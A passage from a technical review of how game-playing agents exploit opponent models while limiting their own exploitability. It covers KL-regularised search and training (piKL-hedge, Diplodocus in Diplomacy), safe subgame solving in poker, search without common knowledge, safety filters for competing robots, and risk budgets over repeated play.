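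If the learner solves a longer game exactly, the tilt, and therefore the limit on divergence, applies in every situation, including rare ones. But a neural network trained on the average penalty over its games has no such limit in situations that rarely occur in them.

### Staying near a precomputed equilibrium

If the baseline is an equilibrium policy, all of the learner's exploitability comes from its departure, which makes the trade-off easy to study. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*, built an exploiting player this way. The learner first computes an equilibrium policy. It then observes repeated samples of the opponent's strategy and, after each one, adjusts its policy to reduce

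−(payoff against the sample) + α × (distance from the equilibrium policy)

The distance adds up squared differences between the learner's and the baseline's action probabilities at each decision point, weighted by how likely the learner's own earlier actions are to lead there. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite if the learner tries an action that the baseline never takes.

Farina and colleagues' main contribution is a way to handle such penalties in large games. They prove that a learner can keep its overall regret low by keeping regret low separately at each decision point, even with a curved penalty added to the payoffs. The leading equilibrium algorithms for poker already split up the problem this way for ordinary payoffs.

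The test games were a ten-card version of Leduc hold'em and a version of the bidding game Goofspiel with four cards per player. The opponent played a fixed strategy, produced by stopping an equilibrium algorithm early, when the two players' possible gains from switching to best responses added up to 0.1. So even a perfect exploiter could win at most 0.1 more than the value of the game. This is a hard setting for a cautious learner, because the possible gain is small and, as Li and Huang's results showed, the losses can be large.

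As Farina and colleagues reduced α, the learner's winnings rose towards those of the full best response, and its exploitability rose too. They present these results only as curves. They call the penalty a scalable proxy for the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable, but they did not compare the method with restricted Nash responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much gain is lost by using the proxy.

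### Penalising both players

So far the opponent has followed a fixed model. A learner can instead assume that the opponent also seeks a high payoff but pays its own penalty for leaving a baseline σ₀. In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner then solves

max_π min_σ u(π, σ) − λ₁ KL(π, π₀) + λ₂ KL(σ, σ₀)

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, study this game when the payoffs are unknown, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) looks for the same kind of equilibrium using only recorded play. Yang and colleagues note that common algorithms converge quickly when the penalty is positive, reducing the remaining error by a constant factor at each step. The penalised game also has a unique solution, whereas the original game may have many equilibria.

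If λ₂ is zero, the opponent can deviate from σ₀ without penalty, and the learner maximises its worst-case value minus its own penalty. The learner could always choose an equilibrium policy π_E, so its exploitability is at most λ₁ KL(π_E, π₀), which is zero if the baseline is an equilibrium. If λ₂ is very large, the opponent is effectively fixed at σ₀, and the learner plays a penalised best response to it. So λ₂ represents how much the learner trusts the opponent model, much as p does in a restricted Nash response. Raising λ₂ can make the learner more exploitable even if λ₁ stays the same.

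Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, measured exactly how the baseline affected exploitability in four small matrix games and Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Exploitability here is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to best responses. When the fixed baseline was an equilibrium, median exploitability was about 0.00000001. When it was a non-equilibrium mixture of an equilibrium and uniform play, exploitability was between 0.08 and 0.25. For scale, the first player in Kuhn poker loses an average of 0.056 a hand when both sides play perfectly.

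DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego at master level, avoids this drawback by periodically resetting the baseline to the current policy. The penalty then helps training converge without tying the final policy to a weak starting point. But like small policy updates, it doesn't cap the total distance from the original baseline, because small changes can add up. Leal found that the original baseline still influenced the result in games with many equilibria. With resets, training that started from a chosen equilibrium usually ended very close to it, with exploitability below 0.0001. These equilibria are equally good against a best-responding opponent, so the choice of equilibrium only affects results against players who make mistakes.

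### piKL-hedge

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted programs that play well but in a recognisably human way. Their baseline is a neural network trained to imitate human players. Their algorithm, piKL-hedge, repeatedly simulates a single simultaneous move. On iteration t, each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

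exp( (Q̄(a) + λ ln π₀(a)) / (κ + λ) ), with κ = 1/(ηt)

Q̄(a) is the average payoff that action a would have earned against the other players' simulated actions so far, and η is a learning rate. At first, κ is large and the policy is a flattened version of the baseline. As κ shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches the exponential tilt. The final policy is the average over all iterations.

Two theorems describe the result. The first holds for any number of players, whatever the others do. After T iterations,

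KL(π, π₀) ≤ (regret/T + D) / λ

where D is an upper bound on the range of payoffs and regret is measured in payoffs minus penalties. The reasoning is that the baseline pays no penalty. If the learner's average penalty were more than D, the learner would have done better by playing the baseline throughout, so its regret would be high. With a suitable learning rate, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so the bound approaches D/λ.

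The second theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which both players run the algorithm. In the limit, neither player can gain more than

ε = max over the two players of λ ln(1/p_min)

by changing its own policy, where p_min is the smallest probability that the player's baseline gives to any action. The proof compares each player's payoff with the largest penalty it could have to pay. To bound the learner's exploitability as this reference defines it, the two players' terms have to be added together, because the learner's policy may rely on the opponent's reluctance to leave its own baseline. For games with several decisions, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a bound of λT ln(1/p_min), where T is now the length of the game.

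According to the theorems, the learner stays close to the baseline when λ is large and close to equilibrium when λ is small. It can do both only if the baseline is itself an equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this conflict in Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide ten coins among three fields and whoever places more coins in a field wins it. With a uniform baseline, exploitability rose as λ increased.

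Both bounds are also loose. In rock-paper-scissors with λ = 1.45, the first bound allows a KL divergence of up to 1.38, although no policy can be further than 1.10 from uniform play. The second allows each player to gain up to 1.59 by switching, but the solution is uniform play for both players, which no one can exploit.

### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues' largest test was no-press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, giving orders simultaneously and without sending messages. Seven equally strong players would average 14.3% each. On every turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation network, evaluates the resulting positions with a second network, and runs piKL-hedge on that turn alone.

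A program with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves better.

Jacob and colleagues then filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. With λ = 0.001, piKL-hedge averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for search without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitation policy. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from search, and the penalty added 1.6 percentage points. Each average had a standard error of 0.7 points, so the pool result is only weak evidence that the penalty increases strength. The first theorem also doesn't guarantee that play stays close to the imitation policy at this value of λ, because its bound on the divergence is 1,000 nats if payoffs range from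 0 to 1.

Results in chess and Go were similar. Standard tree search guided by an imitation network already approximates a KL penalty, although with the two policies in the opposite order. For chess players rated around 1900, adding search to a leading imitation network raised its accuracy in predicting moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. With some settings in the two games, search improved prediction and also won more than 90% of games against the imitation network alone.

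Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended the penalty from search to training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learns by self-play with a penalty for diverging from a fixed human-imitation baseline. It models the other players as having different values of λ, drawn at random on each iteration, so some stay close to human habits and others pursue reward more freely. Diplodocus itself plays with a λ of only 0.0001 for most of the game, which brings it close to a best response to opponents modelled as fairly human.

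The table gives average scores in a pool of programs and in a tournament with human players.

| Agent | Relation to human play | Score against programs | Score against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout training, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | Approximate best response to the imitation policy | 18% | 23% |
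| DNVI | Starts from imitation, then no penalty | 15% | – |
| DORA | No human data | 13% | 13% |

DNVI is another learner that started at a baseline, in this case human play, and drifted away from it during training. It scored about half as much as Diplodocus. DORA's method achieved superhuman results in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did worse than average with seven players. In a game that rewards cooperation, an otherwise strong policy may do poorly if other players don't understand it.

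The tournament had 200 games and 62 human players, with one program and six humans in each game. The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third in the ratings among players with at least five games. Each program played only 50 games, with standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly distinguish it from BRBot.

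These scores measure strength against a population. The human players had little chance to target the program, because all players were anonymous and participants knew only that one of the seven was a program, not which one. BRBot is the closest thing to a trained exploiter in either study, but it targeted the imitation policy. Nobody froze Diplodocus or piKL-hedge and trained an opponent to beat it, so the worst-case score of either could be far lower. Even an equilibrium strategy wouldn't guarantee a minimum score in a seven-player game, since the other six players could combine against the program.

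For two-player zero-sum games, Bakhtin and colleagues prove that if both players use their algorithm, their policies converge without averaging to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. That equilibrium's distance from an equilibrium of the original game depends on λ and the baseline.

### The adversary implied by the penalty

A KL penalty, as noted at the start, hedges against an imagined adversary who alters the rewards within a limited set. Brekelmans and colleagues define that set exactly. The adversary sees the learner's policy and subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, or adds to the reward if Δ(a) is negative. It may choose any changes that satisfy

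Σ_a π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1

in every situation. For any policy π, the worst changes in this set lower its expected payoff by exactly λ KL(π, π₀). So maximising payoff minus the penalty is the same as maximising the worst payoff over the set, and the learner is guaranteed at least the penalised value of its policy for any rewards the adversary may choose.

The worst-case reward changes are Δ(a) = λ ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). The adversary cuts the rewards of actions that the learner takes more often than the baseline does, and raises the rewards of those it takes less often. When the learner plays the exponential tilt, every action has the same modified reward, λ ln Z, so the learner has no reason to change its policy.

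For the rock-paper-scissors learner with λ = 1.45, that common reward is 0.014. The table compares it with what happens when a real opponent switches to scissors.

| Situation | Reward for rock | Reward for paper | Reward for scissors | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.029 |
| Worst rewards in the adversary's set | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
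| Opponent always plays scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.062 |

The guarantee of 0.014 is correct, but it doesn't apply to the last row. The switch to scissors changes the rewards by Δ = −1, 1.25 and −0.25, which makes the sum in the condition about 1.24, so the imagined adversary could not have made that change.

It could not have made a smaller switch either. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so the condition implies

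Σ_a π₀(a) Δ(a) ≤ 0

Under this condition, the adversary cannot reduce the baseline's expected payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play averages zero against every opponent, so a switch of strategy leaves the baseline's expected payoff unchanged. The sum in the condition is then above 1 unless every reward stays the same, so even a slight change in the opponent's strategy falls outside the set for any finite λ. In other games, an opponent that stops making mistakes may reduce the baseline's winnings, and the condition rules that out too.

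The set also contains changes that no opponent could make. In rock-paper-scissors, the rewards for the three actions add up to zero whatever the opponent plays, but the adversary's worst rewards add up to 0.043.

The duality is more useful when the learner's estimates of its rewards may be wrong, for example when it has inferred them from human preferences. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the duality with a learner that crosses a grid to reach a reward worth 5 and loses 1 whenever it steps in water. When the learner is beside the goal, the imagined adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A learner with a stronger penalty hedges against larger changes in reward, but its guaranteed payoff is lower.

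As λ approaches zero, the set shrinks until the adversary can only raise rewards, which cannot hurt the learner. As λ grows without bound, the set expands until the adversary can make any change that doesn't lower the baseline's average payoff. The set includes every switch by a rock-paper-scissors opponent only in that limit, where the learner plays the baseline and gains nothing.

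## Safeguards applied during play

The methods described so far fix the learner's policy before the game begins. In a large game, that policy is usually rough because the program computed it for a simplified version. Once a game is under way, most situations can no longer arise, and the program can compute a finer policy for the rest. Chess programs have always done this. In games with hidden information, however, the new policy can be more exploitable than the baseline, even if the program solves the remaining game perfectly.

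### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains the problem with a small game. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only the opponent sees it. The opponent can either sell the coin or play on. Selling earns it 0.50 on average for heads and −0.50 for tails. If it plays on, the learner guesses the side, and the opponent loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The learner may also forfeit, which gives the opponent 1 and is never a good idea.

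The learner should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. The opponent then earns 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails whether it sells or plays on, for an average of zero. These odds depend on the sale prices. If tails sold for 0.50 and heads for −0.50, the learner should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged.

Suppose the baseline guesses heads 50% of the time, guesses tails 25% and forfeits 25%. It includes a prediction that the opponent plays on 75% of the time when the coin is heads and 50% when it is tails. When the opponent plays on, the learner calculates that the coin is heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.50), or 60%, and re-plans to guess heads every time. If the prediction is right, this turns the learner's average loss of 0.20 into an average gain of 0.20. But an opponent who expects the change will sell whenever the coin is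 heads and play on whenever it is tails, earning an average of (0.50 + 1)/2 = 0.75, compared with at most 0.50 against the baseline.

The mistake was to treat the 60% as fixed, when the opponent controls it by choosing how often to play on with heads and with tails. A better prediction would not help, because an equilibrium opponent plays on equally often with each. Every guess then earns zero against it, so a program that re-plans may again settle on heads every time.

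### Letting the opponent opt out

Brown and Sandholm call this kind of re-planning unsafe subgame solving. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point on, including every situation that the public actions so far leave possible. The basic safe method, resolving, dates from 2014 and has four steps:

1. For each piece of private information the opponent might hold, the program calculates the most the opponent could earn from this point against the baseline. In Coin Toss, that is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails.
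2. It builds an augmented subgame, in which chance deals the opponent's private information. The probabilities reflect chance and the learner's own earlier actions, but not the opponent's. Here they are one half each.
3. The opponent sees what it has been dealt, then either enters the subgame or opts out and takes the amount from step 1.
4. The program finds an equilibrium of this game and plays the learner's part of it.

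An opponent that always opts out earns the amounts from step 1. It cannot average more than that at equilibrium, because the learner could play the baseline, which concedes no more. If the new policy conceded more than the opt-out amount for even one kind of private information, the opponent would enter with that kind, opt out with the others, and average more than this maximum. So the new policy concedes no more than the baseline did, whatever the opponent holds. The opponent can change its earlier play, but this only changes how often it arrives with each kind, and no kind is worth more than before, so exploitability cannot rise.

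In Coin Toss, these conditions require the learner to guess heads at least 50% of the time and tails at least 25%. The baseline already meets them, so resolving may return the baseline unchanged, including its forfeits. A later variant, max-margin solving, looks for the policy with the largest worst-case margin over the opt-out amounts.

| Learner's policy | Heads, tails, forfeit | Opponent's best payoff with heads | Opponent's best payoff with tails | Exploitability |
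|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.50 (sells) | 0.50 (plays on) | 0.50 |
| Unsafe re-planning | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 (sells) | 1.00 (plays on) | 0.75 |
| Max-margin solution | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 0.50 (sells) | 0.25 (plays on) | 0.375 |
| Best policy that resolving permits | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 (sells) | 0 (plays on) | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25%, 75%, 0% | 0.50 (either) | −0.50 (either) | 0 |

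Resolving rules out the equilibrium policy because that policy concedes 0.50 to an opponent who plays on with heads, whereas the baseline conceded nothing. This is too cautious, since that opponent has just turned down 0.50 for selling. Brown and Sandholm call the sacrifice a gift, and their "reach" methods add it to the opt-out amount, which makes the equilibrium policy one of the permitted solutions. If several subgames can follow the same mistake, the program has to divide the gift among them, because adding all of it in each one could leave the opponent better off than if it had sold.

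The table also shows that policies that are equally good in the augmented subgame can differ in the full game. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) proposes a way to choose among them. The method assumes that the opponent sometimes enters when it should opt out, in the proportions that the baseline predicts, so the learner also benefits from playing well after those entries. In poker, dice and bidding games, this never made the result worse and sometimes cut exploitability by more than half. It would not help in Coin Toss, because the baseline predicts mostly heads, so the learner would turn its forfeits into heads guesses and exploitability would stay at 0.50.

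### Measured exploitability in poker

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in shortened versions of no-limit hold'em that end after the flop or the turn, the second and third betting rounds. Their baselines grouped the card combinations in the last round into a limited number of classes, while the re-solved policies distinguished them all. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

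| Method | Small flop game, 30,000 classes | Large flop game, 2,000 classes | Large flop game, 30,000 classes | Turn game, 20,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.1 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 5.4 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 4.3 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 4.1 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Resolving with gifts and estimated values | 2.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

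Unsafe re-planning beat every method with a full guarantee in eight of the nine combinations of game and baseline tested. In the ninth, which used the most detailed baseline for the large flop game, it produced a policy nearly ten times as exploitable as the baseline. Kubíček and colleagues likewise found that unsafe solving does well from a poor baseline and gets worse as the baseline improves, so it is least reliable when the designer already has a good policy.

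The method in the last row replaces the amounts the baseline conceded with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well, and allows for errors in those estimates. It no longer guarantees that exploitability won't rise. Brown and Sandholm prove a weaker guarantee for max-margin solving with estimates, that exploitability exceeds the lowest achievable figure by at most twice the largest error. Even a crude policy can supply good estimates. One simplified game, 0.02% the size of the original, produced a policy for the first player that could be beaten by 112 a hand, but its estimate of the second player's expected winnings was 35, close to the true figure of 37.

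Re-solving also helps when an opponent forces an unfamiliar situation by making a bet that the baseline doesn't cover. Earlier programs treated such a bet as a similar one from the baseline. In a test where the baseline lacked one of three bet sizes, an opponent could win 1,465 a hand against a program that did this, but only 119 against one that re-solved after each unfamiliar bet. Libratus, a program built on these techniques, beat four top professionals by 147 a hand over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

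*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) adapts resolving to neural networks that continue training during play. The paper also shows that a KL penalty offers some protection without an opt-out. If the baseline policies for both players have exploitability ε and the penalty has weight λ, the equilibrium of the penalised game is within a total KL divergence of ε/λ from them. Players can gain little by leaving a near-equilibrium baseline, so the penalty keeps them close to it. This bound applies only to the game that the program solves. If that is a subgame, exploitability in the full game can rise further.

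In experiments with rock-paper-scissors, a fixed baseline kept the learner near equilibrium. When the baseline moved with the learner, the policy drifted towards an exploitable best response, as it can with small policy updates. Resolving improved weak baselines most, but it slightly raised the exploitability of the strongest ones in Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel. The guarantee assumes an exact solution, and training during play was short and noisy.

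### Searching without common knowledge

These methods start by listing every situation consistent with the public information, except for the neural-network version, which samples possible situations. In two-player Texas hold'em there are at most about 1.6 million, one for each pair of hands. In dark chess, also called Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player may have to consider ten million positions, and accounting for what the opponent might believe about them adds 100 trillion or more.

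In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) search only the positions consistent with what the learner itself has seen, and assume that the learner keeps to the baseline everywhere else. This makes the search manageable but loses the safety guarantee.

In the counterexample, chance picks a number that only the learner sees, and then each player chooses heads or tails. The opponent wins if the choices match. Suppose there are 100 numbers, the stake is 1, and the baseline plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number. An opponent who always plays heads wins 0.04 a round on average. When the learner sees a 7, for example, it assumes it would play heads 52% of the time with any other number, so it plays tails to lower the overall rate of heads. It does the same for every number, so it always plays tails, and an opponent who also plays tails wins every round.

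The learner can recover safety by finishing the current game with the old baseline, then writing the new solution into the baseline permanently for later games. Zhang and Sandholm prove that exploitability never rises over the resulting sequence of baselines. In the example, the learner would switch to tails for the first three numbers it encountered, which would bring its overall rate of heads to 50.4%. Its fourth update would set heads to 8% for the fourth number, making the overall rate exactly 50% and leaving nothing to correct. An opponent can influence which updates happen by steering play, but no update makes the learner more exploitable.

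The drawbacks are that the learner gets no benefit in the current game and has to store every solution. Zhang and Sandholm offer two alternatives. The learner can limit re-solving to situations chosen so that the corrections cannot add up. Or, if the baseline is an exact equilibrium, the learner can re-solve everywhere and accept the weaker guarantee that no equilibrium strategy can exploit the result. An opponent can then profit only by leaving equilibrium, which makes it exploitable too.

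Applying the search everywhere without these precautions lowered exploitability in each of nine practical games, for example from 0.171 to 0.077 in a version of Goofspiel. Exploitability rose only in a toy game, a version of matching pennies with 100 numbers, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. A dark chess program based on the search lost 9–1 to the game's top-rated player in 2021. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents the program's successor, Obscuro, which plays at a superhuman level.

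### Exploiting an opponent model during search

A learner that exploits an opponent model usually has to concede something to other opponents, and safe subgame solving aims to concede nothing extra. *Continual Depth-limited Responses* combines search with the restricted Nash response, in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. The search looks a limited number of moves ahead, then uses a value function to estimate what each player would earn if both played well from there.

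The usual augmented subgames do not work here because they give wrong estimates of how much the learner concedes. In one example, a learner that exploits the model concedes 3 to a free opponent, but the resolving version estimates 3.5 and the max-margin version estimates 2. An overestimate makes the learner pass up safe gains, and an underestimate makes it more exploitable than the designer intended.

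The only accurate construction that Milec, Kubíček and Lisý found keeps the earlier part of the game in memory. At each step, the program solves the current subgame together with every part it has already solved on the way there, and applies the value function wherever play could have branched off. The learner's earlier policy stays fixed, but the opponent is free to change its earlier actions. The program therefore has to store and solve one more subgame at each step, and the total work grows with the square of the game's length. This is practical for poker and Goofspiel but not for a long game such as Stratego. It is not known whether a construction of constant size exists.

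In return, the learner gets a bound on its exploitability:

exploitability ≤ gain × p/(1 − p) + error terms

The gain is what the learner earns against the model above the value of the game. An equilibrium policy would score at least zero in the modified game, so the learner's score, p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability, can be negative only because of errors in the value function or in solving the subgames. Without such errors, exploitability is at most the gain when p = 0.5 and at most nine times the gain when p = 0.9. In Leduc hold'em with p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. Milec and colleagues also won 1.774 big blinds per hand from SlumBot, a public program for full no-limit hold'em, but they used a version with no limit on exploitability.

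The value function assumes good play, so the learner misses any mistakes the opponent would make beyond the search depth. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* corrects this by having the modelled opponent keep following the model past that depth, while the free opponent still chooses among several ways to continue.

### Three or more players

The safety proof for resolving requires that whatever the opponent gains, the learner loses. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows how this proof fails with a third player. Suppose the learner's new action takes one point from player A and gives it to player B. If A can avoid the loss by changing its own action, the most A can earn is the same as before, so a check on that amount finds nothing wrong. But A now gains a point by changing its action, so the three policies are no longer in equilibrium.

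Li and Huang measure the damage from an update by the most any one player could gain by deviating. In three-player Kuhn poker, re-solving without an opt-out raised this figure beyond a small tolerance in 80% of updates, and standard re-solving did so in 29%. In three-player Leduc hold'em, the rates were 12% and 2%. They therefore calculate an upper bound on the increase after each update, and keep the baseline if the bound is above the tolerance. This blocked every harmful update while accepting 41% of the standard re-solving updates in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc. With six players, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the re-solving. However, the check covers only one player deviating at a time, so it doesn't limit what the learner could lose to opponents who change strategy together.

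### Safety filters for competing robots

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end line on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In their method, S2C, a learned policy chooses the tactics, and a safety filter sits between that policy and the motors.

The safety filter is trained first, against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. This produces a critic, which judges whether an action is safe even against a worst-case opponent, and a fallback policy trained only to avoid failure. At every control step, the learned policy proposes an action. If the critic accepts it, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest action that the critic accepts, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The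 filter also runs while the robot learns tactics, so the learned policy adapts to the filter's corrections.

Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one, does not increase exploitability if both players use only safe policies. Any safe policy that would improve a player's result is also available in the filtered game, so an equilibrium with the filters is also an equilibrium among safe policies without them. The theorem does not cover the imperfect filter that the robots use, or an opponent that acts unsafely.

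The simulated tests compared S2C with four conventional methods: ending a training game at the first violation, penalising violations, and two ways of limiting the expected number of violations. Each of the four was tested both as trained and with the S2C filter added afterwards. The table gives the percentage of games won against the other methods and the percentage without a safety violation.

| Method | Games won | Won with filter added | Games without a violation | Without a violation, filter added |
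|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C (filter used throughout) | – | 76.5 | – | 90.0 |
| Early termination | 56.0 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 75.9 | 89.2 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6 | 40.5 | 65.3 | 84.3 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 69.1 | 91.5 |

The added filter prevented many violations but barely changed who won. Wu and colleagues explain that the conventionally trained policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

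They estimated exploitability from the same tournament. For each trained policy, they took the opponent with the best record against it and subtracted that opponent's share of losses from its share of wins. They averaged the results over five training runs for each method. S2C scored 0.11 and the others scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The pool included unfiltered opponents, so some were reckless. But nobody trained a new opponent specifically to beat S2C, so its true exploitability could be much higher.

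Wu and colleagues also tested the five methods on a real robot against a human, in a version of the game where one side attacks a line and the other defends it. S2C succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role. Early termination, the next best, succeeded in five of ten as attacker and six of ten as defender. With so few trials, these differences are too small to show which of the two methods is better.

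## Spending a limited risk budget over repeated play

A limit on exploitability applies to each round separately, so the losses it permits add up. A learner that is allowed to lose 0.1 points a round to its worst opponent can lose 100 points over 1,000 rounds. An opponent who meets the same learner many times can plan for this, for instance by faking a weakness to bait it. A designer can limit the total loss by setting a risk budget for the whole match. The main choices are how large to make the budget and whether winnings should add to it.

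### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, start with a budget of zero. Their learner is safe if its expected winnings over the match average at least the value of the game per round, whatever the opponent does. It can therefore take risks only after the opponent has given it a gift, which is a strategy that is not a best response to one of the learner's equilibrium policies. When the learner plays that policy against a gift, it earns more than the value of the game without risking anything.

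Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Uniform play earns zero against every strategy, so an opponent can overplay rock as a feint without losing anything to a learner at the baseline. The learner never gains anything it could risk, so it must always play the baseline to be safe in this sense. Ganzfried and Sandholm prove more generally that a learner can safely leave equilibrium only if the game has gifts, except in trivial games where every policy has the same worst-case value.

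Suppose, then, that the opponent has a fourth move, a fumble, which loses 1 point to rock, paper and scissors alike. Fumbling is a gift, because the uniform baseline earns 1 against it. The learner keeps a running balance k, which starts at zero. In each round it plays the best reply to its opponent model among all policies with exploitability of at most k. After seeing the opponent's action b, it updates the balance:

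k_new = k + u(π, b) − v

If the opponent fumbles in the first round, the balance rises to 1. This is enough for the learner to play paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1. If the opponent next plays rock, the balance rises to 2. If it plays scissors, the balance falls to zero and the learner goes back to the baseline until it receives another gift.

Safety follows from how the balance is updated. At the end of the match, the balance equals the learner's total expected winnings minus the value of the game times the number of rounds. No round can lower the balance by more than its current amount, so it never goes below zero. An opponent who offers a gift as bait therefore can't expect to win back more than they gave up.

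The balance has to count expected winnings, not actual ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner playing the baseline wins the first round a third of the time by luck. If it then risks that point by playing paper against an opponent who plays scissors, it loses the point. If it draws or loses the first round, it has nothing to risk and plays the baseline again. The learner averages zero in the first round and loses a third of a point on average in the second, so it isn't safe.

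Spending the whole balance at once can also be unwise. Suppose the opponent makes one mistake, then plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25% for the rest of a long match. A learner that always plays paper gains 0.25 a round on average, but has a 50% chance of eventually losing the whole balance. If it instead plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, its average gain falls to 0.167 a round, but the chance of losing the balance drops to about 24%.

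An opponent in poker often folds without showing its cards, so the learner can credit itself only with the smallest gift consistent with what it saw. The method also needs an exact equilibrium policy to fall back on. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) notes that the method has worked in small games where the equilibrium is typically known in advance, but that programs for no-limit hold'em have to rely on simplified games. A slightly exploitable baseline can lose a little in every round, even before the learner tries to exploit anyone.

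### Starting with a small loan

Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms have no guarantee on how much they will win from a weak opponent. Their own method provides one by letting the learner lose a small amount that does not grow with the length of the match. It doesn't need gifts, so it also works in rock-paper-scissors.

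The performance measure is regret, the total expected payoff the learner gives up compared with playing one fixed strategy in every round against the same opponent moves. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The learner receives bandit feedback, meaning it sees only the payoff of the action it took.

The algorithm plays a mixture of the baseline π₀ and a policy π̂ that a learning algorithm updates after every round:

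π = (1 − α) π₀ + α π̂

T is the number of rounds, A the number of actions and δ the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any action. The designer first calculates

R = (1/δ) × √(2T ln A)

and sets α to 1/R. Play then proceeds in phases:

1. The learner draws an action from the mixture and observes its cost, which is 1 minus the payoff. It divides the cost by the probability with which it took that action, and records a cost of zero for the other actions. These estimates are correct on average, because an action that comes up rarely gets a proportionally larger figure when it does.
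2. It multiplies each action's probability in π̂ by an exponential factor that shrinks as the estimated cost grows, then rescales.
3. It checks whether some fixed strategy would, by these estimates, have beaten the baseline by more than 2R since the phase began. If so, it doubles α (up to a maximum of 1), resets π̂ to uniform play and begins a new phase.

Müller and colleagues prove two bounds for this algorithm. The learner's expected regret compared with the baseline is at most 1 over the whole match. Its expected regret compared with the best fixed strategy is at most of order √T/δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the opponent plays a fixed strategy with an exploitable weakness, the possible winnings grow in proportion to T, while the learner's shortfall grows only with √T, so in a long enough match the learner collects nearly all the possible winnings.

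The first bound holds because α doubles each phase. Within a phase, the learning algorithm falls at most about R behind any fixed strategy, including the baseline. The mixture gives the algorithm a weight of α, so the learner loses at most αR compared with the baseline, which is 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. But a phase ends only when some strategy has beaten the baseline by 2R. The learning algorithm is at most R behind that strategy, so it has beaten the baseline by at least R. The learner has therefore gained at least 1 by the end of the first phase and another 2 by the end of the second. It starts the third phase at least 3 ahead, so losing 4 would leave it at most 1 behind the baseline.

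This is close to Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, except that the learner starts with a risk budget of one unit. An opponent who wants to lure it into risking more has to lose almost that much more first. In rock-paper-scissors, one unit is 2 points, the range of the payoffs, so a feint can win the opponent at most 2 points over the whole match. A limit of 0.1 on exploitability in each round would let the learner lose that much in 20 rounds.

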